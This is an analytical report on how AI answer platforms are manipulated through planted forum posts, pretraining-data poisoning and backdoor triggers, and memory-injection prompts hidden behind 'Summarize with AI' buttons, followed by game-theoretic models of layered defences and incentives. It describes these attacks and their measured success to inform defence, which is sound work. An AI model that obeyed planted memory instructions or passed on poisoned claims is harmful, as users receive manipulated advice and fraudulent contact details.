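Liu and colleagues use the term "citation–governance gap" for cases where an answer platform repeatedly cites a site whose content is controlled by a separate company with low barriers for newcomers. The answer platform then presents a newcomer's post as evidence to a much larger audience, though it had no say in the post's publication. This can go wrong even when both companies are careful by their own standards.

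The team tested whether manipulators could use the gap by publishing 27 articles on nine sites. The articles covered an invented concept, an opinion in a technology debate and an invented product. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the team could recognise its material in an answer. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited an article about the invented concept.

The averages are less alarming than that result. Over the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated one of the distinctive details. The opinion and the product each reached only three platforms.

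A replication with ten more invented topics, ranging from food to entertainment, gave higher rates. The team published three posts on each topic. For nine of the ten topics, at least one answer cited a post or repeated its details. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated its details. One topic reached no platform, while another reached eight.

None of the ten topics had any competition, however. An assistant searching for something that exists only in three posts will find those posts or nothing. Manipulation was much less successful on the opinion topic, which plenty of people had already written about and which is closer to what someone trying to manipulate hotel recommendations or political views would face. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in other ways too, so they can't attribute the difference to competition alone. The simulation also suggests that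 competition matters. Questions about weight-loss supplements hardly ever exposed the agents to a recurring user-generated page, probably because health authorities' websites dominate the search results.

The platforms also behaved very differently. DeepSeek cited none of the 27 articles in the first week. Qwen ignored the invented concept but cited articles on the opinion and the product. After Perplexity first cited an article on the concept, it cited one in 37% of its answers, but it never repeated any of the planted details. Doubao repeated them in 66%. A platform can therefore send readers to a planted page without repeating the page's claims, so counting citations will overstate how often users read the manipulator's message.

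Source selection does keep some content out. In another experiment, the team published matched articles about obscure travel destinations, one on a site the platforms often cite and one on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the popular site appeared first in all five pairs. On the most successful of the unpopular sites, it took 20 posts to get any reaction. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts went uncited for a week. So a manipulator can't rely on setting up his own website and has to post on sites the platforms already cite, which puts more of the burden on those sites' moderators.

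Those moderators have to act quickly, because an AI can keep citing a page after it is deleted. The team deleted all 27 articles after 11 days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept when the observations ended on day 15. Even if the travel forum in the Corvane case had removed the false phone number after the first complaint, some passengers might have kept receiving it for days. Only the answer platform could have prevented that, by checking that a page still exists before citing it.

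### Manipulation as a service

A manipulator can hire a generative engine optimization firm to do all this. Liu and colleagues found 13 such firms, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. The firms typically write or rewrite content and monitor assistants' answers, and some also distribute posts across many sites. Some claim hundreds of clients, but nobody has checked these claims.

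The team bought the cheapest service available from one vendor, for $14, and asked the vendor to promote an invented medical-imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had placed 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented terms. A single purchase on a topic without competition doesn't show how often such services work, but it does show that trying takes no skill and little money. The cost of trying matters a great deal in Varian's sketch of an attacker who weighs costs against gains.

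Much of the trade is ordinary marketing, and Liu and colleagues think nobody should label a single page as paid promotion without outside evidence. They suggest looking for patterns, such as accounts that suddenly change subject and near-identical posts on several sites at once. The evidence is scattered, though. Operators of a publishing site can see an account's history but not which assistants cite it. Operators of the answer platform can see the citation but usually not the history, and only the vendor and the client know about the payment.

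### Training data

A manipulator can also try to influence the model during training. In pretraining, developers first train a language model on an enormous archive of text, mostly from the public web. They then use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant. Text planted in the archive could affect answers even when the assistant doesn't search the web.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the size of these archives offers little protection, because a manipulator needs a nearly constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the total. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) on text that included documents containing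 a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model produced gibberish when given the phrase, even though the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but 100 documents were not enough.

The number 250 has since become a standard warning, but it applies to a crude effect, making a model produce gibberish when it sees a secret phrase. It doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model recommend a particular hotel. Souly and colleagues also inserted the documents directly into the training data, and they did not test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Several studies from 2026 address these gaps.

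In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an outsider could get text into the archive by commenting on other people's web pages. They followed simulated comments through the processing that turns raw web pages into a public training dataset. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. The comment survived conversion to plain text on 72% of those pages, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters for quality and language, so a comment aimed at a random page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. On this estimate, a manipulator trying to insert 250 documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Software could do that, but it is a far bigger operation than adding a comment to one popular Reddit thread.

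Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When such text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% without it. Most of the effect disappeared after the later training that turns a model into an assistant, when the figures were 54.0% with the text and 51.3% without it. The larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones.

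A hidden trigger may be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one during pretraining. It survived later training on clean data and worked more often in larger models. The two studies found opposite effects of model size, but they tested different things, and their largest models had 1.3 and 4 billion parameters. Commercial models are much bigger, so it would be rash to extend either trend to them.

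Even when false text changes what a model states, it may not change much else. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When tested directly on the facts, the models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of cases. But when each model's yes-or-no answers were used to pick a capital from eight cards, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Some models showed the reverse pattern, still favouring the correct capital when tested directly but giving answers that led to the wrong card.

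Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, although most of the questions never mentioned arson. It often failed to reproduce the number but still repeated the story. However, the posts made up 1.76% of the training text, roughly ten thousand times the share of poisoned text in the training of Souly and colleagues' largest model. A real manipulator could hardly achieve that, except perhaps on a subject or in a language with very little text.

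Few parties can intervene on this route. According to Graf and colleagues, site owners decide whether strangers can comment, crawler operators decide what to collect, and developers decide what to filter out. They suggest that developers strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare versions of a page over time, but they haven't tested these ideas. An answer platform that licenses someone else's model can do little about the model's training data, except make the assistant search for facts instead of recalling them. Users can do even less, because a claim learned in training comes with no source to check.

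### Memory and hidden instructions

Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to insert favourable instructions into the memory that some assistants keep about their users. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary was an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products.

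All 31 were real businesses, and some probably thought of this as marketing. Ready-made code for such buttons was freely available, and its promoters advertised it as a growth hack.

The researchers counted attempts but don't report how many assistants stored the instruction or how many later recommendations changed as a result. They say that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Microsoft's own Copilot. The scenarios in their report, such as an executive who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical.

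Moderation can't help here, because the website's owner is the manipulator. The answer platform is mostly responsible for preventing this, since it decides what may enter the memory. Microsoft lists several protections in Copilot, including filters for known patterns and a separation between the user's instructions and outside content. That separation is harder to maintain when a link fills in the request, because the text arrives where the user normally types. A simple remedy would be to ask the user before storing anything that came in through a link.

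Users can do more to protect themselves on this route than on the other two. They can check where a button leads before clicking, and most assistants let them read and delete stored memories. But Microsoft concedes that people who suspected something wouldn't know how to confirm it. A user may click the button in March and receive the biased advice in June, with nothing to connect the two.

Web pages, documents and emails can also carry hidden instructions, which developers try to train models to ignore. That training doesn't help against the posts that Zhang and Liu and their colleagues studied, because a sentence praising a restaurant looks like evidence rather than an instruction. A model that ignored all such sentences would be useless for recommending restaurants.

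### Attempts and victims

Apart from Microsoft's count and the reports from Reddit moderators, most of this evidence comes from experiments whose organisers took care not to hurt anyone. Many attempts at manipulation are known outside the laboratory, but few of their effects have been measured.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published enormous quantities of propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, reports that the network's material is in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and that there are signs that models have absorbed it. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models. But developers filter the archive before training, so material in it does not necessarily reach a model.

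Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubt that the flooding works. In a small study, they found that chatbots occasionally refer to Kremlin-linked sites, but found little evidence that manipulation was the reason. They think the references appear where reliable sources have left a gap. Both accounts could be true, since a network may intend to manipulate and succeed only where nobody else has written anything. Liu and colleagues' results with invented topics fit this explanation well. If it is right, people outside the chain of forum, platform, developer and user can also help defend AI answers. A newspaper that covers a neglected subject, or an airline that makes its phone number easy to find, gives assistants something better to cite.

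Governments are also paying for attempts to manipulate AI answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts a Guardian report on a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days to try to make chatbots argue for Israel. According to a researcher who investigated the site, an advertising firm built it and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Nobody has shown that the site changed any chatbot's answers. It may have had little effect, because a new website with no reputation resembles the self-hosted pages that assistants ignored in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

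The clearest victims are still the people who called planted phone numbers, who know they were cheated because money disappeared from their accounts. Someone who chose a mediocre accountant or a useless supplement on an assistant's advice will probably never learn that the advice was manipulated, so the shortage of other known victims is weak evidence that there are few.

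## Which structure fits the chain that produces an AI answer?

Planted content has to get past every layer on its route to the answer, so defenders' efforts along a single route add up, as in a total-effort problem. But a manipulator can often choose between routes, so the answer is only as safe as the route with the smallest total, as in a weakest-link problem. The mathematics comes from network security, and applying it to AI answers is an inference. The percentages in the Corvane examples are invented.

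### One route

Suppose the travel forum's moderators let through 40% of planted posts. The answer platform's source filter passes half of those, the model repeats 30% of what the filter passes, and 90% of users act on the answer without checking it. A planted phone number then finds a victim with probability

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.054,

or 5.4%. Multiplying the rates assumes that the layers fail independently, so a post that has fooled the moderators is no more likely than any other to fool the model.

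To compare this with Varian's rules, define a layer's effort by its result: a layer with effort *x* lets through e^(−*x*) of the planted content it sees. Multiplying such terms adds their exponents, so an attack succeeds with probability

e^(−*x*₁) × e^(−*x*₂) × e^(−*x*₃) × e^(−*x*₄) = e^(−(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄)).

The attacker's success depends only on the sum of the efforts, so this is a total-effort problem. The four efforts in the example are 0.92, 0.69, 1.20 and 0.11, which add up to 2.92. Halving the rate of any one layer (the forum, the platform, the developer or the users) adds 0.69 to the sum and cuts the attacker's success to 2.7%.

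Under this definition, a unit of effort gives the same protection at every layer, but the work it requires differs. To halve its rate, the forum might need a team of moderators, while the platform might need a week of programming. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) study a version they call weighted total effort, which measures effort by investment and weights each party's investment by how much it reduces another's risk.

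### A choice of routes

The fraudster could instead put a "Summarize with AI" button on a website, with a hidden request that the assistant remember his number as Corvane's. This request bypasses both the forum's moderators and the source filter. If the platform has no separate check on what enters the memory, only the model and the user can stop an attempt, and 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of attempts succeed. A fraudster who can use either route will choose this one.

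If *S* is the sum of the efforts on a route, the attacker's success rate is e^(−*S*) on the route where *S* is smallest. The sum is 2.92 for the forum post and 1.31 for the planted memory. The table shows what several improvements would achieve.

| | Forum post succeeds | Planted memory succeeds | Attacker who can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.4% | 27% | 27% |
| Moderators let through 20%, not 40% | 2.7% | 27% | 27% |
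| Model repeats 15%, not 30% | 2.7% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Platform adds a memory filter that lets through 20% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Memory filter and better moderation | 2.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Memory filter and better model | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Better forum moderation doesn't reduce the success of an attacker who can switch routes, because he would use the other route anyway. But halving the model's rate halves his success, because both routes go through the model.

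*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) applies the same formula to systems such as electricity networks, where an intruder moves from one computer to the next. It represents the possible moves as a graph. The probability that each step succeeds falls exponentially with the investment in defending it, and the attacker takes the path most likely to succeed.

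In their model, the defenders catch an attacker who fails at any step and remove him. But a fraudster whose post fails can post again, which makes the early layers less effective. If he posts 13 times, as the vendor in the $14 experiment did, the chance that at least one post gets past the moderators is 99.9%. If the filter and the model treat all copies alike, his overall success rate rises from 5.4% to 13.5%, the same as if the forum had no moderators. If their results for each copy are independent, it rises to about 50%.

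Other forums matter too, because each starts a separate route, though all the routes pass through the same filter, model and user. If ninety-nine travel forums moderate strictly and one doesn't moderate at all, a fraudster goes to that one and again succeeds 13.5% of the time. Unless the platform stops reading the lax forum, moderation across the web is therefore close to a pure weakest-link problem, at least among the sites that assistants tend to cite.

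### Effort that covers every route

Abdallah and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed budget should find the smallest set of steps that cuts off every path to the target and divide the whole budget equally among those steps. If all paths share a step, the defender can spend the whole budget on it.

For example, suppose three undefended routes lead to an answer and the defender has three units of effort. Attacks succeed 5% of the time if the defender puts all three units into a layer that every route passes through, compared with 37% if each route gets one unit.

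This result holds only if all routes start out equally easy to attack. If they don't, defending the weakest route can work just as well up to a point. In the table, the memory filter cuts the attacker's success rate from 27% to 5.4%, and the same effort spent on the model would do no better against an attacker who can choose the route. Beyond that point, a stricter memory filter doesn't help further, but a better model does. A shared layer is also the safer choice for a defender who doesn't know which route is weakest.

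People may spread their effort too thinly even when they know the layout. Abdallah and colleagues consider defenders who, like many people in psychological experiments, overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. One of their examples has a shared first step, two parallel paths of two steps each, and a shared last step. An unbiased defender puts everything into the shared steps. By their formula, a defender with a fairly strong bias (0.5 on a scale where 1 means none) puts a third of the budget into the parallel paths. An attacker uses only one of those paths, so the sixth of the budget spent on the other is wasted. If the defender has three units to spend, attacks succeed 8.2% of the time instead of 5%.

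Of the defences against manipulation, only the model and the user cover every route to an AI answer. The source filter covers retrieved pages from all sites, but not memory or training data, and each site's moderators cover only their own site. This is a reason to invest in the model's judgement first, provided that judgement really is a single layer.

A developer might need three different pieces of work to halve the rate on all three routes, and much of the advantage of a shared layer would then disappear. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions helps against the button but not against a forum post that reads like honest advice, and a false claim absorbed in training is a different problem from both.

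Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of an insurance company's assistant, also with numbers chosen for illustration. When users type malicious instructions, the model lets through 40% of them, a filter on the user's input 30% and a filter on the output 50%, so 6% get past all three. When the instructions arrive in a retrieved document, the input filter is almost useless because the document doesn't pass through it. The model alone lets through 80%, the input filter reduces this only to 76%, and the output filter reduces it to 42%.

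A further defence brings the figure to 4.2%. One model reads the untrusted documents and passes only a structured summary to a second model, which has access to tools but never sees the originals. This would work less well for Corvane, since a faithful summary of the forum post would still contain the false number. Layers also hinder honest users. With the input and output filters in place, the assistant in this illustration wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests.

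### When layers fail on the same content

Engineers call layered protection "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) prefers it to searching for one extremely dependable safeguard, because no single technique makes AI safe enough. But the benefit depends on the layers being independent, so that they fail at different times (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026).

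In the extreme case, everything that gets past the strictest layer also gets past the others. The forum post then succeeds 30% of the time instead of 5.4%, because the model is the strictest layer and the others block nothing more. The planted memory also succeeds 30% of the time. Only the largest effort on a route counts, so each route is now a best-shot problem.

Partial overlap is more likely, and it can still do a lot of damage. Suppose half of all planted posts are polished and half are crude, and that the layers would treat them as follows if each layer saw every post:

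| | Polished posts | Crude posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators let through | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Source filter lets through | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model repeats | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| Users act on it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Success against all four | 27.7% | 0.1% | 13.9% |

Each layer has the same average rate as before, but overall success is 13.9% instead of 5.4%. A fraudster who notices the difference will write only polished posts and succeed 28% of the time. Testing the layers separately and multiplying the averages would underestimate that rate by a factor of five.

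Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes this experiment and a newer one by Nogueira and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in programs written by twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that AI models checking the actions of AI agents tend to miss the same ones, whereas a model and a set of fixed rules fail almost independently.

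The forum, the platform and the developer might well all rely on language models to judge whether a text looks genuine, in which case a fluent post could pass all three checks for the same reason. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with planted posts. Checking a phone number against a verified directory, or having the user look it up on the airline's website, would probably be less likely to fail along with them, because neither check depends on how the post reads. A weak check that uses different information can therefore add more protection than a second strong check of the same kind.

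### What each route costs the attacker

So far the attacker has chosen the route with the highest success rate, which makes sense if every attempt costs the same. If costs differ, he should compare the cost per success. Suppose a forum post costs $1, roughly what the vendor charged, and planting a memory costs $10 because he first has to lure someone to his website. Each success then costs him $18.50 through the forum and $37 through memory, so he chooses the forum even though far fewer attempts succeed there.

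This reverses the earlier conclusion about moderation. Halving the moderators' rate now raises the fraudster's cost per success through the forum from $18.50 to $37. Further improvement is wasted, because the fraudster would switch to planting memories.

If an attempt costs *c*, a success costs *c*e^*S* on average, or e^(*S* + ln *c*). The attacker's cost therefore acts like one more layer on the route. Making attempts ten times as expensive adds as much protection as 2.3 units of effort, which is more than any layer in the Corvane example provides. A forum may gain more protection by making newcomers earn a reputation before they can post than by reading posts more carefully.

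Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), whose team at Microsoft attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, describe the goal of practical security in similar terms in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They argue that no system is completely secure, so defenders should try to make a successful attack cost more than it brings in. They also report that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that real attackers tend to choose the simple ones. If a victim is worth $500 to the fraudster, the defenders in the example would have to make a success through the forum 27 times as expensive and one through the memory route about 14 times as expensive. For the forum, at $1 a post, that means reducing his success rate to 0.2%.

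### Between the minimum and the sum

Some manipulators can't or won't switch methods. A company may be willing to put a button on its own website but not to post under false names, and a propagandist may own hundreds of websites but know nothing about assistants' memories. Against someone limited to the forum, the total-effort formula applies again, and better moderation helps as much as a better model.

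With a mixture of attackers, the truth lies somewhere between the two rules. Hirshleifer described such cases in a 1985 correction to his original paper. He had drawn the diagram for the weakest-link rule wrongly, and noted that it would have been closer to correct for an intermediate rule. To build such a rule, rank the contributions from smallest to largest and add them up with weights:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

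This is total effort if all the weights are 1, and weakest link if the first is 1 and the others are 0. Weights that fall gradually give the cases in between. For example, with weights of 1 and ¼ for two routes, a unit of effort on the weaker route counts four times as much as one on the stronger.

Naghizadeh and Liu use a smooth approximation of the minimum, which is easier to work with because it has no sudden jumps. Applied to routes, their formula replaces the success rate on the weakest route with

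(e^(−ρ*S*₁) + e^(−ρ*S*₂) + …)^(1/ρ).

As ρ grows, this measure approaches the strict weakest-link rule. At ρ = 1, it is the sum of the success rates on all the routes, which is the expected number of successes if each route has its own attacker and each attacker tries once.

For the forum and the memory, the sum is 5.4% + 27% = 32.4%, or about one success for every three pairs of attempts. Halving the moderators' rate lowers the sum by about a twelfth, to 29.7%. Halving the model's rate lowers it to 16.2%. So improving moderation now helps, but improving the model's layer still helps far more. This ranking holds for any value of ρ, as long as the improvement to the model works on both routes.

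No one knows how many manipulators can switch. The best evidence comes from payment cards. When British banks began to require a PIN instead of a signature, fraud in shops fell, but criminals took cloned cards to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud without a physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast (Böhme and Moore, 2010). Con artists who moved their fake phone numbers from search results to chatbots have been similarly flexible, though the companies with the buttons may be less adaptable.

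### Waiting to see where attackers strike

The British banks knew roughly where the weak points were and still misjudged how quickly the criminals would move. Böhme and Moore call their model of such situations the iterated weakest link. In it, a defender can pay to block each of several possible attacks but knows only roughly what each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and in each round uses the cheapest unblocked attack, if it is profitable. The defender sees which attack was used and can block it before the next round.

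In their example, the defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which costs him $25,000 if it succeeds. The table compares a defender who must choose all his defences at the start with one who can add more later.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Can add later: defences bought at the start | Can add later: rounds with an attack |
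|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (σ = 4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (σ = 8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender with only one chance to buy protection buys slightly more as a precaution when he is a little unsure which attack is cheapest. When he is very unsure, he buys none, because a dozen defences are useless if the cheapest attack is one of the thirteen they don't stop. A defender who can add defences later starts with fewer and adds others where attacks reveal weaknesses. Under moderate uncertainty, he suffers more attacks than the defender with one chance, but his return on security spending is 53% instead of 31%. A sensible strategy may therefore allow some attacks to succeed.

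For an answer platform, this could justify watching what manipulators do before spending heavily on any one route. Waiting makes the most sense where attacks are easy to notice and quick to fix. Victims of false phone numbers complain, for example, and the platform can change its source filter within days. Hardly anyone notices a biased hotel recommendation, so the platform could wait for years without learning where the weak point is. Waiting also works poorly for training data, because the developer may have to retrain the model to remove a planted claim. A company can rely less on victims' complaints by attacking its own product, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair.

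Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs and warn that waiting may be bad for everyone else. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives a formula for estimating how much this matters. In its model, an AI company chooses how quickly it finds weaknesses before attackers do and how quickly it repairs the system after an attack. An attacker then decides how hard to search. He gives up if the product of the two speeds is at least *vr*/*c*, so faster repair can make up for slower discovery. Here *v* is his gain for each day that an attack keeps working, *r* is how productive his search is, and *c* is what the search costs him.

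Deterring the attacker may still not be worth the money. If the speed of repair is fixed and existing defences don't already deter him, the company will buy full deterrence only when a unit of discovery speed costs no more than *Lc*/(2*vr*), where *L* is the company's own loss for each day that the attack works. If an answer platform bears a tenth of the harm from a false phone number and its users bear the rest, the most it will pay per unit of discovery speed to deter the attacker is a tenth of what it would pay if it bore all the harm.

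## Do developers and platforms leave the work to one another?

A company is most tempted to leave protection to others when its effort would help everybody and nobody would pay for it. Forum moderators are in this position. Model developers are only partly in it, because they can charge more for a safer model. An answer platform's source filter mostly protects the platform's own users, so its incentive to filter depends mainly on how much of the harm falls on the platform.

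### A developer and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. In its example, travel agencies use the model in chatbots that may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines or lose reputation after such accidents. The developer doesn't, but it can charge the agencies a higher fee for a safer model because that model is worth more to them.

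The developer first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. Each firm then decides how much safety data of its own to add. Finally, the firms compete for customers.

If the developer collects *n* units of data and firm *i* adds *k*ᵢ, the firm ends up with the equivalent of

*k*ᵢ + (*n* + 1)^ρ

units of its own data. The 1 stands for the safety that the model had before any extra training. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data carries over to the firm's particular task. If ρ = ½, 24 units from the developer give a firm only as much safety as 5 of its own. But every firm gets those 5, whereas the data that a firm collects helps only that firm.

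Each further unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the last, so each firm has a target and adds whatever the developer has left undone. Suppose that ten firms each want the equivalent of 10 units, that a unit costs 1 whoever collects it, and that the developer and each firm split the gains from their deal equally. (These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Tsoy's formulas for a flat subscription fee.)

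| | Developer collects | Each firm adds | Safety data per firm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 80.25 |
| Cheapest way to reach the target | 24 | 5 | 10 | 74 |

The developer underinvests because it doesn't receive the full value of what it provides. Going from 5.25 units to 24 would cost it 18.75 and save the firms 25. But the developer has already spent the money by the time they negotiate the fee, and it gets only half the savings, or 12.5. The firms together would pay more, but each bargains alone. If the developer charges by the amount of text processed instead of charging a flat subscription, it invests even less.

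Users are equally safe in both rows of the table, because the firms make up for what the developer leaves out. As in Varian's model, the wrong party does some of the work. But the developer has a stronger reason to contribute than the first mover in that model, who may leave everything to the platform, and that reason becomes stronger as the number of customers grows. If 40 firms had the same target, the developer would supply all 10 units and the firms none.

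Competition pushes in the other direction. A firm with a safer model has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Taking customers doesn't raise the industry's total profit, so the firms together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. With ten firms selling fairly similar products, each might aim for twice as much safety data as they would choose jointly.

A level of safety that is too high to maximize the industry's profits isn't necessarily too high for the public. If the calculation also counts what customers gain from cheaper products, the same ten firms overshoot the best level by only about 3%, and that figure excludes any harm from accidents that customers bear themselves. Tsoy also finds that adding firms lowers each one's profit and therefore the amount it wants to spend on safety.

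A minimum safety standard for the firms' finished products raises safety only if it exceeds the level they already choose. It never reduces the developer's investment, unlike in an earlier model where weak safety rules backfire. A minimum for the developer's model mainly shifts work from the firms to the developer. In the example, requiring the developer to collect 24 units makes nobody safer, because the firms cut back by the same amount, though it saves the industry 6.25. Safety improves only if the requirement exceeds 99 units. If either rule is too strict, the firms may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market.

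For AI answers, the firms would be answer platforms that license another company's model. A company that both develops the model and runs the platform, as OpenAI and Google do, has no fee to negotiate and keeps the whole gain.

However, the model covers ordinary accidents, where nobody adapts to the defences. A fraudster would look for the platform that had added the least data of its own, and would rewrite his posts once an AI model had learned to discount the old ones. Tsoy also assumes that accidents cost the firm money, but in the Corvane case the passenger bears almost all the cost.

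### When a platform spends nothing

How much a firm spends when it bears only part of the harm follows from a formula in Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*. A firm uses AI on a scale α and spends *d* on security. An attack succeeds with probability α/(α + *d*) and then costs the firm λαθ, where θ is the AI's capability and λ the severity of the loss. The firm wants to keep the sum of its expected loss and its security spending,

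[α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ + *d*,

as low as possible.

With no spending, every attack succeeds, and the first dollar of security saves λθ dollars. So if λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing. Above that threshold, the best amount is *d* = α(√(λθ) − 1), and attacks succeed with probability 1/√(λθ). Suppose that λθ would be 9 if an answer platform bore all the harm from manipulated answers, and that α is 100:

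| Share of the harm the platform bears | λθ | Spending | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 200 | 33% |
| Half | 4.5 | 112 | 47% |
| A fifth | 1.8 | 34 | 75% |
| A tenth | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |

A platform at the bottom of the table does nothing because it has too little to lose. It isn't free riding, since nobody else is protecting its users. The 100% figure is a result of the formula leaving out all other defences, but the threshold is plausible. It means that a modest change in what the platform stands to lose can determine whether it does anything.

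Capability matters because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access, so a successful attack does more damage. An assistant that dials the false number and pays the fraudster is more dangerous than one that only displays the number. Higher capability can push a firm over the threshold or lead it to use AI less. With λ = 4 and a fairly well-prepared organisation, raising capability from 1 to 4 reduces the best scale of use from 3 to 2, and the scale returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. An answer platform might likewise decide that its assistant shouldn't give out phone numbers at all. However, Choi has in mind attackers who break into a firm's own systems, and someone can plant a forum post without doing that.

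### Who pays the moderators?

On Reddit, unpaid volunteers do much of the work of deleting planted posts, and manipulation has given them more of it.

In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and longevity, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Companies that sell these products were flooding the community with posts meant for chatbots to pick up, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Members may now discuss the two subjects only in weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). This defence also restricts honest members, who can no longer start their own discussions of these subjects. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Wikipedia's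 editors have noticed similar floods of promotion.

It is unclear how much the weekly threads protect AI answers. Burying a planted comment among many others is not enough. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads. The addition made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, yet agents that received it named the invented product in 30–53% of their reports. Weekly threads could still help if assistants retrieve them less often, or if moderators find it easier to watch one thread than fifty.

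Volunteers also vary in how well they catch falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that well-organised Reddit communities police misinformation much more than others, some of which consistently upvote unreliable material. They also describe an editor who added hundreds of invented articles about Russian history to Chinese Wikipedia, where the hoax went undiscovered for over a decade.

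Some platforms pay for the posts they use. Google pays Reddit roughly $60 million a year, though Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* reported in July 2026 that Reddit might give up the money to stop Google from using Reddit's discussions to answer questions. Such deals are a small part of Reddit's business. Everything other than advertising made up about 5% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when advertising brought in $762 million of $805 million, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*.

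Reddit's "everything else" revenue, which includes data licensing, was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Reddit hits 116M users as Google search traffic remains flat*. Investors had hoped for more, and Reddit's shares fell 21% after it reported results without announcing any new licensing agreements, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

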